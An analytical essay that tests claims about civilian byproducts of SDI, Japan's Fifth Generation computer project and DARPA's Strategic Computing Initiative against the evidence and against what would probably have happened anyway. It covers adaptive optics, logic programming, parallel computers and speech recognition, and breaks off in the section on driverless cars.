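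Hundreds of times a second, an adaptive optics system measures the distortion in a reference star's light and bends a flexible mirror into a shape that cancels it. SDI researchers wanted to use the same method in reverse. The air would spread out a laser beam fired from the ground at a missile, so the mirror would distort the beam in advance in a way that the air would cancel.

The method needs a bright reference close to the target, but most of the sky has no suitable star. A laser guide star is an artificial substitute. Some systems use laser light scattered back by the air several miles up. Others use a yellow laser to make a thin layer of sodium atoms glow about 55 miles above the ground.

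Adaptive optics and laser guide stars both predate SDI. The astronomer Horace Babcock proposed adaptive optics in 1953, and by the 1970s the military was developing it to photograph satellites. The physicist Will Happer suggested the sodium guide star to the Pentagon in 1982, a year before Reagan announced SDI. His proposal was secret, so the French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie had to come up with laser guide stars independently, and published the idea in 1985. European astronomers were using adaptive optics with natural stars by 1989, before the American military declassified its work in 1991.

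SDI added a great deal of money and experience. After declassification, it gave equipment and software to the National Science Foundation's astronomy program and paid to install a system on the 60-inch telescope at Mount Wilson in California. Montanarelli's cautious claim that this "may save civilian astronomers years of research and development" holds up.

Some of that benefit only made up for time that astronomers had lost to secrecy. Astronomers could have started building these systems years earlier if the Pentagon had published its results in the mid-1980s. The stronger claim that SDI gave astronomy adaptive optics is exaggerated.

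Montanarelli also compared the $12 million to $20 million cost of a ground telescope using adaptive optics with the Hubble Space Telescope's $1.5 billion cost. This comparison overstates the savings because, as he acknowledged, Hubble can observe ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground.

### Lasers for surgery

In 1984 Congress added research on medical uses of the free-electron laser to SDI's budget. The program had five regional centers and an expected budget of $15 million a year, less than half of one percent of SDI's 1987 research budget. Its medical results came from research Congress had ordered, not as accidental byproducts of missile defense, and Congress could have given the same money to a medical agency.

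A free-electron laser fires electrons at close to the speed of light past a row of magnets that push them from side to side, and the electrons give off light as they swerve. Operators can choose the wavelength by changing the energy of the electrons or the strength of the magnets, so a surgeon could in principle pick one that diseased tissue absorbs and healthy tissue mostly doesn't. John Madey invented this kind of laser at Stanford University in the 1970s.

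Heritage exaggerated the medical promise of free-electron lasers, which it expected to allow operations on cancers, eyes and bones that were then impossible or very dangerous. The laser needs a particle accelerator, which is too large and expensive for an ordinary hospital. Surgeons at Vanderbilt University first used the laser on a patient in 1999, to remove part of a brain tumor, and the technique remained experimental. The program did teach researchers about how laser light affects tissue, which may have improved surgery with smaller lasers.

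Advocates also credit SDI with the eye tracker used in laser eye surgery. The surgeon reshapes the cornea with many short laser pulses, but the patient's eye is never completely still. In the late 1990s a Florida company, Autonomous Technologies, introduced a system that followed the eye with laser radar and redirected the pulses to match. This resembles tracking a missile, but NASA claims the same tracker as a spinoff of its research on docking spacecraft, and SDI's 1992 and 1994 reports do not feature it among their success stories.

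SDI's part in developing the eye tracker is unclear. Both agencies may have contributed, and contract records could show how much of the work each one funded. Other manufacturers used video cameras to follow the eye, so surgeons would probably have had trackers within a few years anyway.

### Clementine and the DC-X

Clementine was a small spacecraft, designed mostly under SDI, that SDI's successor launched to the Moon in January 1994. Its military purpose was to test about two dozen lightweight technologies in deep space, using the Moon as a convenient target for the sensors. It orbited for about two months and took nearly two million pictures, which gave scientists their first detailed color map of the whole Moon. It was then supposed to visit an asteroid, but a software error used up the fuel that controlled its orientation.

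Missile defense research did produce valuable lunar science, as claimed. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization says it launched Clementine in less than two years for $75 million. That was remarkably cheap for a lunar mission, although NASA contributed tracking and scientific staff. NASA's next lunar orbiter, in 1998, carried no camera, and the next spacecraft to photograph the Moon from orbit, a European one, arrived in 2004. Without Clementine, scientists would probably have waited several more years for a map like the one it produced.

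The DC-X, or Delta Clipper Experiment, was a rocket that took off and landed upright. SDI wanted it because the shield would have required a great many launches, and a reusable rocket that reached orbit without dropping stages might have made them cheap. Therefore, only its later civilian uses could count as spinoffs.

McDonnell Douglas built the DC-X for about $60 million and first flew it in August 1993. The 1994 report exaggerates when it presents the DC-X as a demonstration of "single-stage-to-orbit technology". The rocket never climbed much above 10,000 feet, and it reached only a tiny fraction of the 17,500 miles an hour needed to stay in orbit. It did show that a rocket could hover, land on its tail and fly again soon afterward. NASA took it over, and in 1996 it toppled and burned when a landing leg failed to extend.

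It is unclear whether the DC-X sped up the development of reusable rockets, which have become a large business since SpaceX landed a booster from an orbital launch in 2015. Some DC-X engineers went to work for Blue Origin, which also lands its rockets upright, so the project may have helped by training them. But nearly twenty years passed between the last DC-X flight and the first of these landings, and the companies had to solve much harder problems of speed and heat.

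### The Soviet collapse

Some of SDI's defenders think its most valuable byproduct was the end of the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, considered Reagan's decision to pursue SDI the most important of his presidency. *SDI*, a January 1987 article in *Physics Today*, credits the program with bringing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to the negotiating table in 1985 and 1986. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, tested the claim about the Soviet collapse against Soviet documents. He found that the Soviet government approved many missile defense and space weapons projects in 1985, but that many of these were already under way or were projects weapons designers already wanted. Soviet experts soon concluded that they could defeat a shield with much cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys. Podvig's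 evidence counts heavily against the idea that SDI bankrupted the country, although it can't exclude some effect on Gorbachev's thinking. Whether SDI hastened the collapse is undecided, but the documents give that claim little support.

### Comparing the products with the forecast

Nobody has published a reliable total for sales of SDI's spinoffs, but the forecast of $5 trillion to $20 trillion can be judged without one. To reach even the lower figure, the roughly 170 products on the market in 1994 would have needed average sales of about $29 billion each.

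Cataract surgery was one of the largest markets SDI's office hoped to enter. The president of Aura Systems, the company behind the magnetic bead, expected four million operations a year worldwide within a decade, at $3,000 to $5,000 each. The procedure never caught on, but even if Aura had captured every operation at the highest price, it would have earned $20 billion a year and needed 250 years to reach $5 trillion.

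Later products could add to the total. The most valuable candidate is extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing computer chips, but it came more from the laboratories that built lasers for fusion than from SDI. Even if SDI were given generous credit for a few such technologies, the total would fall far short of trillions of dollars. Both the sales forecast and Ionson's claim of an "industrial revolution" were exaggerated.

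The Council on Economic Priorities came much closer when it predicted that commercial spinoffs would be small compared with the program's cost, which turned out to be over $30 billion. The hip implants, EPICS and a few years' head start in astronomy are worth something, but no one has shown that they are worth a large part of that sum.

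## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project leave behind?

Japan's Fifth Generation project produced new programming languages, some results in pure mathematics and a few hundred well-trained researchers, but its computers never sold well. The project is easier to judge than SDI because its researchers published most of their work.

### The plan

In the 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked the nonprofit Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) to work out what kind of computer the country should develop next. JIPDEC published its plan in the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). JIPDEC expected the new computers to be in wide use in the 1990s. People would talk to them in everyday language, and the computers would translate, give expert advice, and help Japan save energy and care for its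 aging population.

The computers were supposed to do all this by logical inference. Most programs are lists of instructions that a computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Here is a two-line program in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

```
parent(ann, bob).  parent(bob, carol).
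grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

In the first line, Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's. The second line defines X as a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If someone types `grandparent(ann, Who)`, the computer can find the answer without the programmer having told it how to search. It sets X to Ann, finds that Y can be Bob and Z can be Carol, and answers "Carol".

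Each step of this kind is a logical inference. If Ann had five children, five processors could look for her grandchildren at the same time, one for each child. The planners therefore hoped that logic programs would run well on parallel computers, which have many processors working at once. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reports that they aimed for a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and one billion inferences a second. David Kahaner followed Japanese computing for the US Office of Naval Research, and most of his summary reprints an account by Koichi Furukawa, who helped plan the project.

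MITI paid for the work in three stages:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–92 | A complete prototype, then a year of evaluation and improvement | ¥24.6 billion |

These rounded figures add up to slightly more than the ¥54.15 billion that Ishikawa gives.

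### The inference machines

MITI and the computer companies set up an institute called ICOT to run the project. ICOT first built PSI, a workstation for running an extended version of Prolog. PSI's processor took up more than ten circuit boards, while each processor in the later parallel inference machines, known as PIM, needed only one. ICOT built several models of PIM, the largest with 512 processors. Kahaner's figures imply that each processor made roughly 200,000 inferences a second, so 512 of them would just have reached the bottom of the target range if they lost no time coordinating.

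Prolog had a serious drawback on parallel machines. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, it undoes its last choice, but by then another processor may have acted on that choice. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in Britain and Ehud Shapiro in Israel had designed logic languages that avoided this problem. In these languages a rule can begin with a test, called a guard, and once the test succeeds, the program commits to that rule and discards the alternatives.

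Kazunori Ueda of ICOT simplified this approach in a language called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). A guard in GHC can read the values it receives but can't change them. If it needs a value that isn't there yet, it waits for another process to supply it, so the processes stay coordinated without extra instructions. ICOT turned GHC into a practical language, KL1, and used it to write PIMOS, the operating system of the parallel machines. Unlike Prolog, KL1 did not search through alternatives automatically, so programmers had to write the search themselves.

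ICOT's machines could not compete with ordinary computers. In *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, wrote that one could criticize the institute for naively trying to leapfrog standard microprocessors, which were getting faster every year. Their makers could spread the cost of each new design over a huge number of customers. ICOT's processors were useful mainly for logic programs, which ordinary workstations could also run quickly as compilers improved.

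Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* goes further, claiming that a Fifth Generation computer with up to 1,000 processors could not outperform a single Intel chip. This is probably exaggerated, at least for tasks that are easy to divide among processors. But customers also had to consider the price and whether the machine would run the software they already owned.

Furukawa was still optimistic in 1993. He expected that by 2000 a parallel inference machine the size of a large cabinet could make a billion inferences a second. He based this on the project's record of quadrupling the speed of a single processor every three years. But ordinary microprocessors were improving at a similar rate, and nobody built the machine he described.

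### Concurrent logic programming and Erlang

Furukawa called GHC, a concurrent logic programming language, the achievement most important to the project's success. Since designing such a language was part of ICOT's mission, only its uses elsewhere count as byproducts. GHC also built on the work of Clark, Gregory and Shapiro, so ICOT did not invent concurrent logic programming.

GHC did influence later research. In the late 1980s, Michael Maher and Vijay Saraswat developed concurrent constraint programming, which generalized GHC and its relatives. In these languages, processes share partial information, for example that a number is greater than 5, and each waits until it knows enough to continue. Ueda traced this development in a 2018 retrospective, *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*. He is an expert on the subject but not neutral, since he designed GHC. The claim that the project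 influenced programming language research holds up, although industry used few of the resulting languages.

Erlang would be a much more valuable descendant. The Swedish company Ericsson developed it in the second half of the 1980s to program telephone exchanges, and WhatsApp later used it to carry messages for hundreds of millions of people. A link with ICOT seems plausible because Erlang also runs many processes at once and its inventors wrote the first version in Prolog.

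But Prolog comes from Marseille in the early 1970s, not from Japan. Erlang's processes also communicate by sending each other messages, while KL1's fill in shared variables. Ericsson's engineers did know of Parlog, a later language by Clark and Gregory, so Erlang and KL1 both owe something to the same British research. The claim that Erlang came from the Fifth Generation project is false, unless someone finds evidence that Ericsson borrowed from KL1 itself.

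### Open problems in algebra

ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, produced the project's clearest scientific byproduct. It tries to build an example that satisfies a set of logical conditions. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, it has proved that no such example exists.

Some of its best results concerned quasigroups. The multiplication table of a finite quasigroup is a square grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, as in a sudoku without the smaller boxes. Mathematicians wanted to know whether grids of certain sizes could also satisfy an extra equation, such as ((yx)y)y = x for every x and y. About 10^37 ten-by-ten grids satisfy the row and column rule, too many to check one by one against the equation.

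MGTP filled in the grid step by step and gave up on a branch as soon as it found a contradiction. This suited a parallel machine, because different processors could explore different branches with little communication. In 1993 Masayuki Fujita, John Slaney and Frank Bennett reported that they had settled several open cases using MGTP on one of ICOT's parallel machines.

The claim that MGTP settled open problems in algebra is true, but the mathematicians probably didn't get their answers much sooner than they would have without ICOT. Slaney had his own program for such problems, and Mark Stickel in California soon wrote another. Both programs ran on ordinary workstations and solved many of the same cases.

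### Free software

ICOT gave its software away, but according to Kahaner, most of it ran only on ICOT's own machines. ICOT offered a version of the KL1 programming language for ordinary Unix computers, but it was too slow and limited for large programs and was mainly useful for learning the language.

MITI therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project, from 1993 to 1995, partly to make the software work on ordinary computers. ICOT expected the first new version for general users to be ten times faster than the old one. The port made KL1 available to people without special hardware, but by then they had many other languages to choose from, and KL1 never became widely used. ICOT did release its software free of charge, but any claim that this was a large benefit to the world is exaggerated.

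### A generation of researchers

Tick thought the project's less obvious success was training people. Researchers from rival companies worked side by side at ICOT, used email when it was rare in Japanese companies, and met academics through its working groups. They were expected to publish their results and present them abroad. Tick believed ICOT produced an unusually high proportion of PhDs for a Japanese research organization, and several of its researchers became professors. He called these opinions unsubstantiated and gave no numbers.

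Japan may have been less likely than other countries to get this benefit without such a project. American engineers often changed employers and took their knowledge with them, while many Japanese engineers stayed with one company for life. ICOT borrowed its researchers from their employers for a few years and then sent most of them back. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, concluded that this was an effective way around the limited mobility of Japanese researchers and that the project helped knowledge to spread, but they doubted that it could be a model for future projects.

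ICOT was an expensive way to train researchers. Even if 500 people passed through it, the project spent about ¥108 million, or more than $800,000, on each of them. Tick himself wondered whether building these networks took a national project of this size. His recommendation is an argument for paying for training directly. He proposed a permanent institute of computer science, which he thought would have all of ICOT's good effects without the pressure to produce advanced technology by a deadline.

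The companies also gained experience designing processors, but Tick presumed that they could have gained it from a more conventional machine. The claim that ICOT trained a generation of computer scientists is plausible, but nobody has compared those scientists' careers with those of similar engineers who stayed at their companies, so how much they owed to the project is unknown.

### The foreign evaluators

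In June 1992 ICOT held a workshop where foreign researchers evaluated the project. The *Proceedings of the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* contains reports or remarks by 18 foreign contributors, many of them specialists in logic programming. They included Clark and Shapiro, whose languages had been the starting point for GHC, so ICOT was partly asking them to judge their own ideas. In the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*, the organizers thanked participants for their cooperation and encouragement over the previous ten years.

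The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel called the project an "outstanding success" in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), and he was unusually open about his criteria and his connections. He had been in touch with the project's leaders since 1979 and had lectured at the conference that launched it in 1981. In 1990 he encouraged ICOT's planners to emphasize automated theorem proving, the field to which MGTP belongs. Bibel admitted that readers might consider him biased, but asked what was wrong with sharing a vision in science.

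Bibel described four ways to judge the project. An accountant would check the results against the 1981 targets. Bibel felt that the project had met all its core targets, but he thought this standard rather meaningless for basic research. A journalist would compare the results with what the public had been led to expect. An economist would look at the economic impact, which Bibel judged "probably close to zero", making the project a "total failure" so far by that standard. He chose the fourth standard, which he called the scientist's, and compared the world with what it would have been without the project.

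Bibel's standard is essentially additionality, which is the right standard for judging byproducts, but he applied it loosely. He listed scientific achievements and new institutions without estimating which of them would have come about anyway, or what else Japan could have done with ¥54 billion. He also thought the economic impact would probably become enormous in the long run, but more than thirty years later there is little sign of this.

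Bibel was also too quick to dismiss the accountant's approach. He said the public had mistaken a broad vision in the original plan for the project's final targets. That is only partly fair, because the plan listed machine translation and the understanding of speech and pictures among its 26 research themes. ICOT did some work on natural language but concentrated on parallel machines and their software, so anyone who remembered the plan in 1992 had reason to ask what had happened to the rest of it.

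The evaluators with fewer ties to ICOT knew less about its field. Alain Michard of France wrote in his *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) that this was his first direct contact with ICOT's researchers. His background was in other areas, so he left the science to others and commented on how the results could be used. The specialists' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the project was worth its cost, though their account of the technical work may well be accurate.

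### Was competitiveness ever a goal?

Critics have often called the project a failure because it produced no commercial success. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They argue that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it achieved this. They first published their study in 1995 through the research institute of MITI, the ministry that had paid for the project. They also co-wrote the 1997 article on research consortia with a third researcher, so the two studies aren't independent.

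The launch documents contradict the word "never". In its 1981 report, JIPDEC said the project would help the Japanese computer industry develop more creative technology and would give the country "a means of bargaining power". It also wanted information industries to help Japan "meet international competition". JIPDEC (1982) reprinted these aims after the launch conference.

Part of the plan supports this defense. JIPDEC repeatedly said that Japan should stop following other countries and contribute something of its own, and Furukawa remembered the planners wanting to move away from catching up with foreign industry. The plan also promised prototypes by 1990, not products, so it would be unfair to call the project a failure only because ICOT's machines didn't sell.

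The planners saw no conflict between helping the world and helping Japanese companies. It was also unclear at the start whether everyone would share in the results. At the launch conference in October 1981, the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would receive all the results, and what would happen once the research came close to industrial use.

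Competitiveness was a goal of the project, but the documents are consistent with the view that basic research mattered more to the planners than quick sales.

### The programs it provoked

The Fifth Generation project may have had its largest effect outside Japan. Government delegations left the 1981 conference worried. According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, they concluded that Japan had a better way of organizing industrial research and might come to lead the world in computers. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme and the European Commission with ESPRIT, both of which paid companies and universities to do research together. A group of American companies founded MCC, a joint research organization, and DARPA used the Japanese project to argue for its own program.

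Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who had also lectured at the conference, thought these programs changed European research permanently. He wrote that before 1981 companies and universities had little contact, even within the same country. By 1992 his own university worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Bibel called Alvey, ESPRIT and MCC a direct consequence of the Japanese project, along with ECRC, an industrial research center in Munich.

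The claim that foreign research programs were a "direct consequence" of the Fifth Generation project is strongest for Alvey, which the British government planned soon after its delegation returned from the Tokyo conference. Ray (1993) also describes Alvey as a response to the Japanese project. The claim is exaggerated for ESPRIT and MCC. Before the conference, the European Commission had begun talking to the large electronics companies about joint research, and American executives were already worried about Japanese competition in memory chips. The Fifth Generation project probably made both programs start sooner or grow larger.

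Some of this research was useful. ECRC, a Munich laboratory funded by European companies, developed CHIP, a language that combined logic programming with efficient methods for handling constraints, such as the rule that two trains can't use the same platform at once. Companies used CHIP and its successors to plan timetables, factory schedules and deliveries. This may be the most valuable commercial result of the enthusiasm for logic programming in the 1980s.

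These programs were also expensive. Alvey alone had a budget of about £350 million, more than $500 million at the time, so it cost more than the Japanese project that prompted it. If its research was worth, say, £400 million, the net benefit would be only £50 million, and even that assumes Britain would otherwise have done no similar research and its researchers had no more valuable work to do. Nobody has made this calculation with real figures for all the programs.

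Better research in Europe was a success if MITI wanted to help the whole world, but not if it wanted Japanese companies to take the lead in computers, because it had provoked foreign governments into paying for research by those companies' rivals.

Finally, the foreign governments were reacting to a mistaken forecast that Japan would come to dominate the computer industry through inference machines. A project can cause as much alarm by exaggerating its prospects as by having good ones, so the size of the reaction is weak evidence of the quality of the research. The claim that the project helped to provoke large research programs abroad is sound, but whether the world was better off as a result is undecided.

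## What did DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative leave behind?

The Strategic Computing Initiative helped make parallel computers practical, gave speech researchers common tests for their systems, and paid for a robot van whose builders went on to influence driverless cars. DARPA had promoted the program partly as an answer to the Japanese project, but it did not produce the intelligent machines the agency had promised.

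The fullest history of the program is Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 book, *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before the historians had finished, and it never gave them complete access to its records. The book is therefore incomplete in places, but less likely to be biased in the agency's favor. According to accounts that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request, the program spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

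### The plan

DARPA drew the program as a pyramid. The bottom layer was shared facilities, such as computer networks and a chip-making service. Researchers would use these to design better chips for parallel computers fast enough to run artificial intelligence (AI) programs that could see, understand speech and reason. The top layer was three military applications: a driverless vehicle to scout battlefields, an assistant to advise fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

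Much of the reasoning was supposed to come from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. A rule for the pilot's assistant might be that if fuel pressure is falling and the pump is working, a valve is probably stuck.

Each layer depended on the ones below it. If each of the four lower layers had an 80% chance of delivering what the next one needed, the chance that all four would do so was 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

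Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve the technology broadly and see which applications became possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought that Congress would not pay for anything so vague. In a history of the three applications written for the Good Science Project, Eric Gilliam explains that Cooper put them at the center of the proposal so that politicians could see what they were buying. But DARPA planned to spend only $48 million on them in the first three years, or 16% of the total, and $159 million on the underlying chips, computers and AI research.

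Cooper's approach won the funding, but it also bound DARPA to three public promises. Faster computers and better speech recognition were among the plan's own goals, so only their civilian uses count as spinoffs.

### What happened to the three applications

Naval battle management came closest to success. The developers installed their software next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to fix. By 1987, some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours could be finished in 90 minutes with the software. It fell short of the plan mainly because developers had to build each expert system by hand for a particular job, while DARPA had hoped for general-purpose software that could reason about almost anything once given the rules.

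The pilot's assistant worked only in simulations. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and suggested how to evade an attack, but it needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. Faster computers could have solved that problem, but the assistant's several expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and it could not reliably recognize some of the maneuvers it was supposed to interpret. By about 1991 it was clear that the assistant would not reach the cockpit.

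The land vehicle was the biggest disappointment. DARPA estimated that it would need a computer that could run at least 10 billion instructions a second, when ordinary machines ran 30 or 40 million. The contractor, Martin Marietta, passed its early demonstrations, but changes in light and shadow made the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. The Army had never asked for a robot scout, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988.

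By then the rest of the program was changing direction. Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's research on computer design, had become preoccupied with building a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. He and officials from other agencies planned a new program in high-performance computing to tackle "grand challenges" such as forecasting the weather and designing drugs. Congress passed a law supporting it in 1991. Strategic Computing ended in June 1993, and according to Roland and Shiman, almost no one noticed.

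In their view, the layers of the pyramid never connected. The parallel computers succeeded, but most AI programs of the time worked through a problem one step at a time and could not easily use thousands of processors at once. An advocate can credit the parallel computers to Strategic Computing as a byproduct or to high-performance computing as its first achievement, but shouldn't count them twice.

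### The Connection Machine and its rivals

DARPA had been paying for parallel computers since the 1960s, so the claim that Strategic Computing invented them is false. Gilliam describes one of them in a separate essay, the ILLIAC IV, which DARPA commissioned from the University of Illinois. It cost $31 million instead of $8 million and reached a twentieth of the planned speed, partly because its designers tried so many new components at once. Squires had studied that project and asked his contractors to introduce only one or two new things at a time.

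His favorite machine was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis designed as a graduate student at MIT. It had up to 65,536 simple processors, all carrying out the same instruction on different pieces of data. To brighten a picture of 256 by 256 dots, for example, each processor could add the same amount to one dot, so the whole picture would change in a single step. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, received $3 million from DARPA in 1984 for a prototype with a quarter of the processors, and another $1.65 million for the full version. The company also raised $16 million from private investors, and it finished both prototypes ahead of schedule.

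Thinking Machines had much less success with commercial customers. *Computer technology* (2003), John Alic's review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 90% of the company's computers went to federal agencies or defense contractors. DARPA bought some of the machines and subsidized at least two dozen others, so sales are poor evidence of what the computers were worth to their users. The first model could not run FORTRAN, the language most scientists used. Many owners of the second model largely ignored its thousands of simple processors and relied on the more conventional ones added for arithmetic. The company went bankrupt in 1994, soon after it lost DARPA's support.

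The Connection Machine was one of several designs that DARPA supported, and a fair test should include the others.

| Machine | Builder | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | BBN | Began before the program; DARPA paid to expand it from 10 processors to 128 |
| Warp | Carnegie Mellon | Intel helped turn it into a smaller version, iWarp |
| DADO | Columbia | DARPA dropped it after the prototype, but AT&T developed the design and the Navy tried it on a submarine |
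| Non-Von | Columbia | DARPA dropped it after the prototype; Thinking Machines reused its method of reading disks |
| Compact LISP machine | Texas Instruments | Ran a language popular in AI, but researchers were already turning to ordinary workstations |
| Touchstone | Intel | Became a commercial supercomputer, the Paragon |

Touchstone is better evidence of value than the Connection Machine. DARPA intended the Delta, a Touchstone prototype, as an experiment, but the researchers who saw it wanted a larger version. DARPA contributed $9.3 million to the larger machine only after a group of users had raised money for it. Many of these users depended on public money, but they could have spent it on other things.

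The claim that Strategic Computing made parallel computing practical is exaggerated. John Hennessy, a computer designer at Stanford, told Roland and Shiman that conventional designs kept reaching a limit and that Squires had shown designers how to get past it, but others found a way too. Intel's parallel computers grew out of a machine that Caltech had begun before Strategic Computing. In 1988, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the Department of Energy, made three scientific programs run hundreds of times faster on a 1,024-processor computer from another company, nCUBE. Those results suggest that large parallel computers would have proved practical within a few years anyway.

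Like the Connection Machine, graphics processors, the chips that now run most AI programs, apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once. Some of the methods for programming them come from Guy Blelloch, who worked on the Connection Machine. Strategic Computing therefore contributed some ideas about how to use graphics processors, but the chips themselves did not come from the program. Nvidia, the leading maker, developed its chips with money from people who wanted better video games.

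### Cheap chips for universities

In the 1970s, universities could design chips but rarely afford to have them made. Manufacturers produce chips on thin silicon disks called wafers, and a single wafer could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Each manufacturer also had its own design rules, so learning Intel's rules prepared a student to work only at Intel.

Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox wrote a simpler set of chip design rules that could be translated for any manufacturer. The rules expressed every distance as a multiple of one basic unit, so engineers could shrink a whole design by making the unit smaller. Conway then collected designs over DARPA's computer network and had many of them made on the same wafer. In the spring of 1980, 250 designers from 15 universities and research organizations took part. When Xerox no longer wanted to run the service, DARPA paid the University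 of Southern California to take it over under the name MOSIS.

Sharing a wafer made chips far cheaper. In 1988 a production run cost $50,000 to $60,000, but a researcher could buy a single small chip for $258. MOSIS also allowed for manufacturing faults by making extra copies. If 40% of a certain kind of chip usually failed, it made three copies of each design, which left about a 6% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) that all three would fail.

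MOSIS officially opened in January 1981, more than two years before DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing, so the claim that the program created it is false. The best-known designs associated with MOSIS, the simplified processors from Berkeley and Stanford that influenced much of the later computer industry, were also under way by the time the plan was published.

The program helped MOSIS grow. By May 1987 DARPA had committed about $89 million to one of its contracts with the institute that ran the service, and Roland and Shiman think about half came from Strategic Computing. The number of projects rose from 258 in 1981 to 1,790 in 1985. It then fell sharply when DARPA had budget problems, though worldwide demand for chips was also falling. The claim that Strategic Computing helped many more students and researchers make chips holds up, but nobody has estimated what those chips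 were worth. Without the program, DARPA would probably have kept the service going on a smaller scale.

### Who paid for Mach?

Mach is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which divides a computer's memory and processors among running programs. Richard Rashid and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon began writing it in the mid-1980s. They wanted the same operating system to work on computers with one processor or many. The computer company NeXT built its operating system around Mach, and Apple bought NeXT in the 1990s. Macs and iPhones still contain code descended from Mach, so it may be the most widely used product with a connection to Strategic Computing.

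DARPA supported the Mach kernel, but it isn't clear how much of the money came from Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman list Mach among the program's projects in 1990, when at least 150 sites were using it, but that doesn't show who paid to start it. Mach built on Accent, a kernel Carnegie Mellon had written before the program began. In the late 1980s, one of DARPA's office directors deliberately blended Strategic Computing's money with the agency's ordinary research funds. The original contracts might show which budget paid for Mach's first years, or they might show only a mixture.

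DARPA helped pay for Mach, but it is undecided whether Strategic Computing was responsible for it. Neither claim would show that people owe their iPhones to DARPA. NeXT could have used another kernel, and its engineers would still have had to write most of the rest of the system.

### Speech recognition and its shared tests

Strategic Computing did not invent speech recognition either. DARPA had funded an earlier speech program in the 1970s. After DARPA cut it back, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, IBM, the engineering firm BBN and the Institute for Defense Analyses kept working, and by the time Strategic Computing began, they had developed the statistical method that made the later systems successful.

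The method chooses the words that are most probable given the sound. For each candidate word, the computer multiplies a score for how well it fits the sound by how common it is in that setting. Suppose a recording from a naval headquarters fits "chip" slightly better than "ship", with scores of 0.4 and 0.3. If "ship" makes up 2% of the words people say there and "chip" only 0.1%, the products are 0.006 for "ship" and 0.0004 for "chip", so the computer correctly chooses "ship".

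Strategic Computing's main contribution was a fair way to compare speech recognition systems. A laboratory that reported 95% accuracy on one person speaking slowly might have had a worse system than one that reported 90% on recordings of strangers. Under Charles Wayne, who took over the speech program in 1988, DARPA gave every laboratory the same recordings and brought the researchers together each year to compare results, at meetings his office director called "bake-offs". If one laboratory's new idea reduced its errors, the others could see that it worked and copy it.

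By the fall of 1989, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system could recognize a 1,000-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy. A dictation system from Dragon Systems, a small company, had a 30,000-word vocabulary, but it had to adapt to each user and handled only 30 words a minute. Neither would have been much use in a noisy cockpit. Gilliam points out that speech research nevertheless kept its original target of a 10,000-word vocabulary, while many programs lower such targets along the way.

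Strategic Computing gave speech researchers shared tests that helped them make progress. Competing laboratories would probably have been slow to create such tests without a common sponsor, because they had little reason to pay for recordings that would help their rivals just as much. Crediting the program with modern speech recognition is an exaggeration, because the central method was older than the program and companies and governments have paid for decades of research since.

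### From the land vehicle to driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most impressive technology that anyone traces to Strategic Computing. The usual account starts with the program's failed land vehicle, continues through a robot van called Navlab and a steering program called ALVINN, and ends with the DARPA Grand Challenges, a series of races for driverless vehicles that began in 2004.

The land vehicle drew on computer vision research that DARPA had funded since the 1970s, and the University of Maryland supplied methods for finding the edges of a road in an image. In May 1985 Martin Marietta's vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 meters in about 1,000 seconds, which is slower than most people walk. It steered from live camera images for about 85% of the way and from a stored estimate of the road for the rest. The project showed how badly existing methods worked outdoors, and the Strategic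 Computing Initiative raised DARPA's annual budget for vision research from $2–3 million to $8–9 million.

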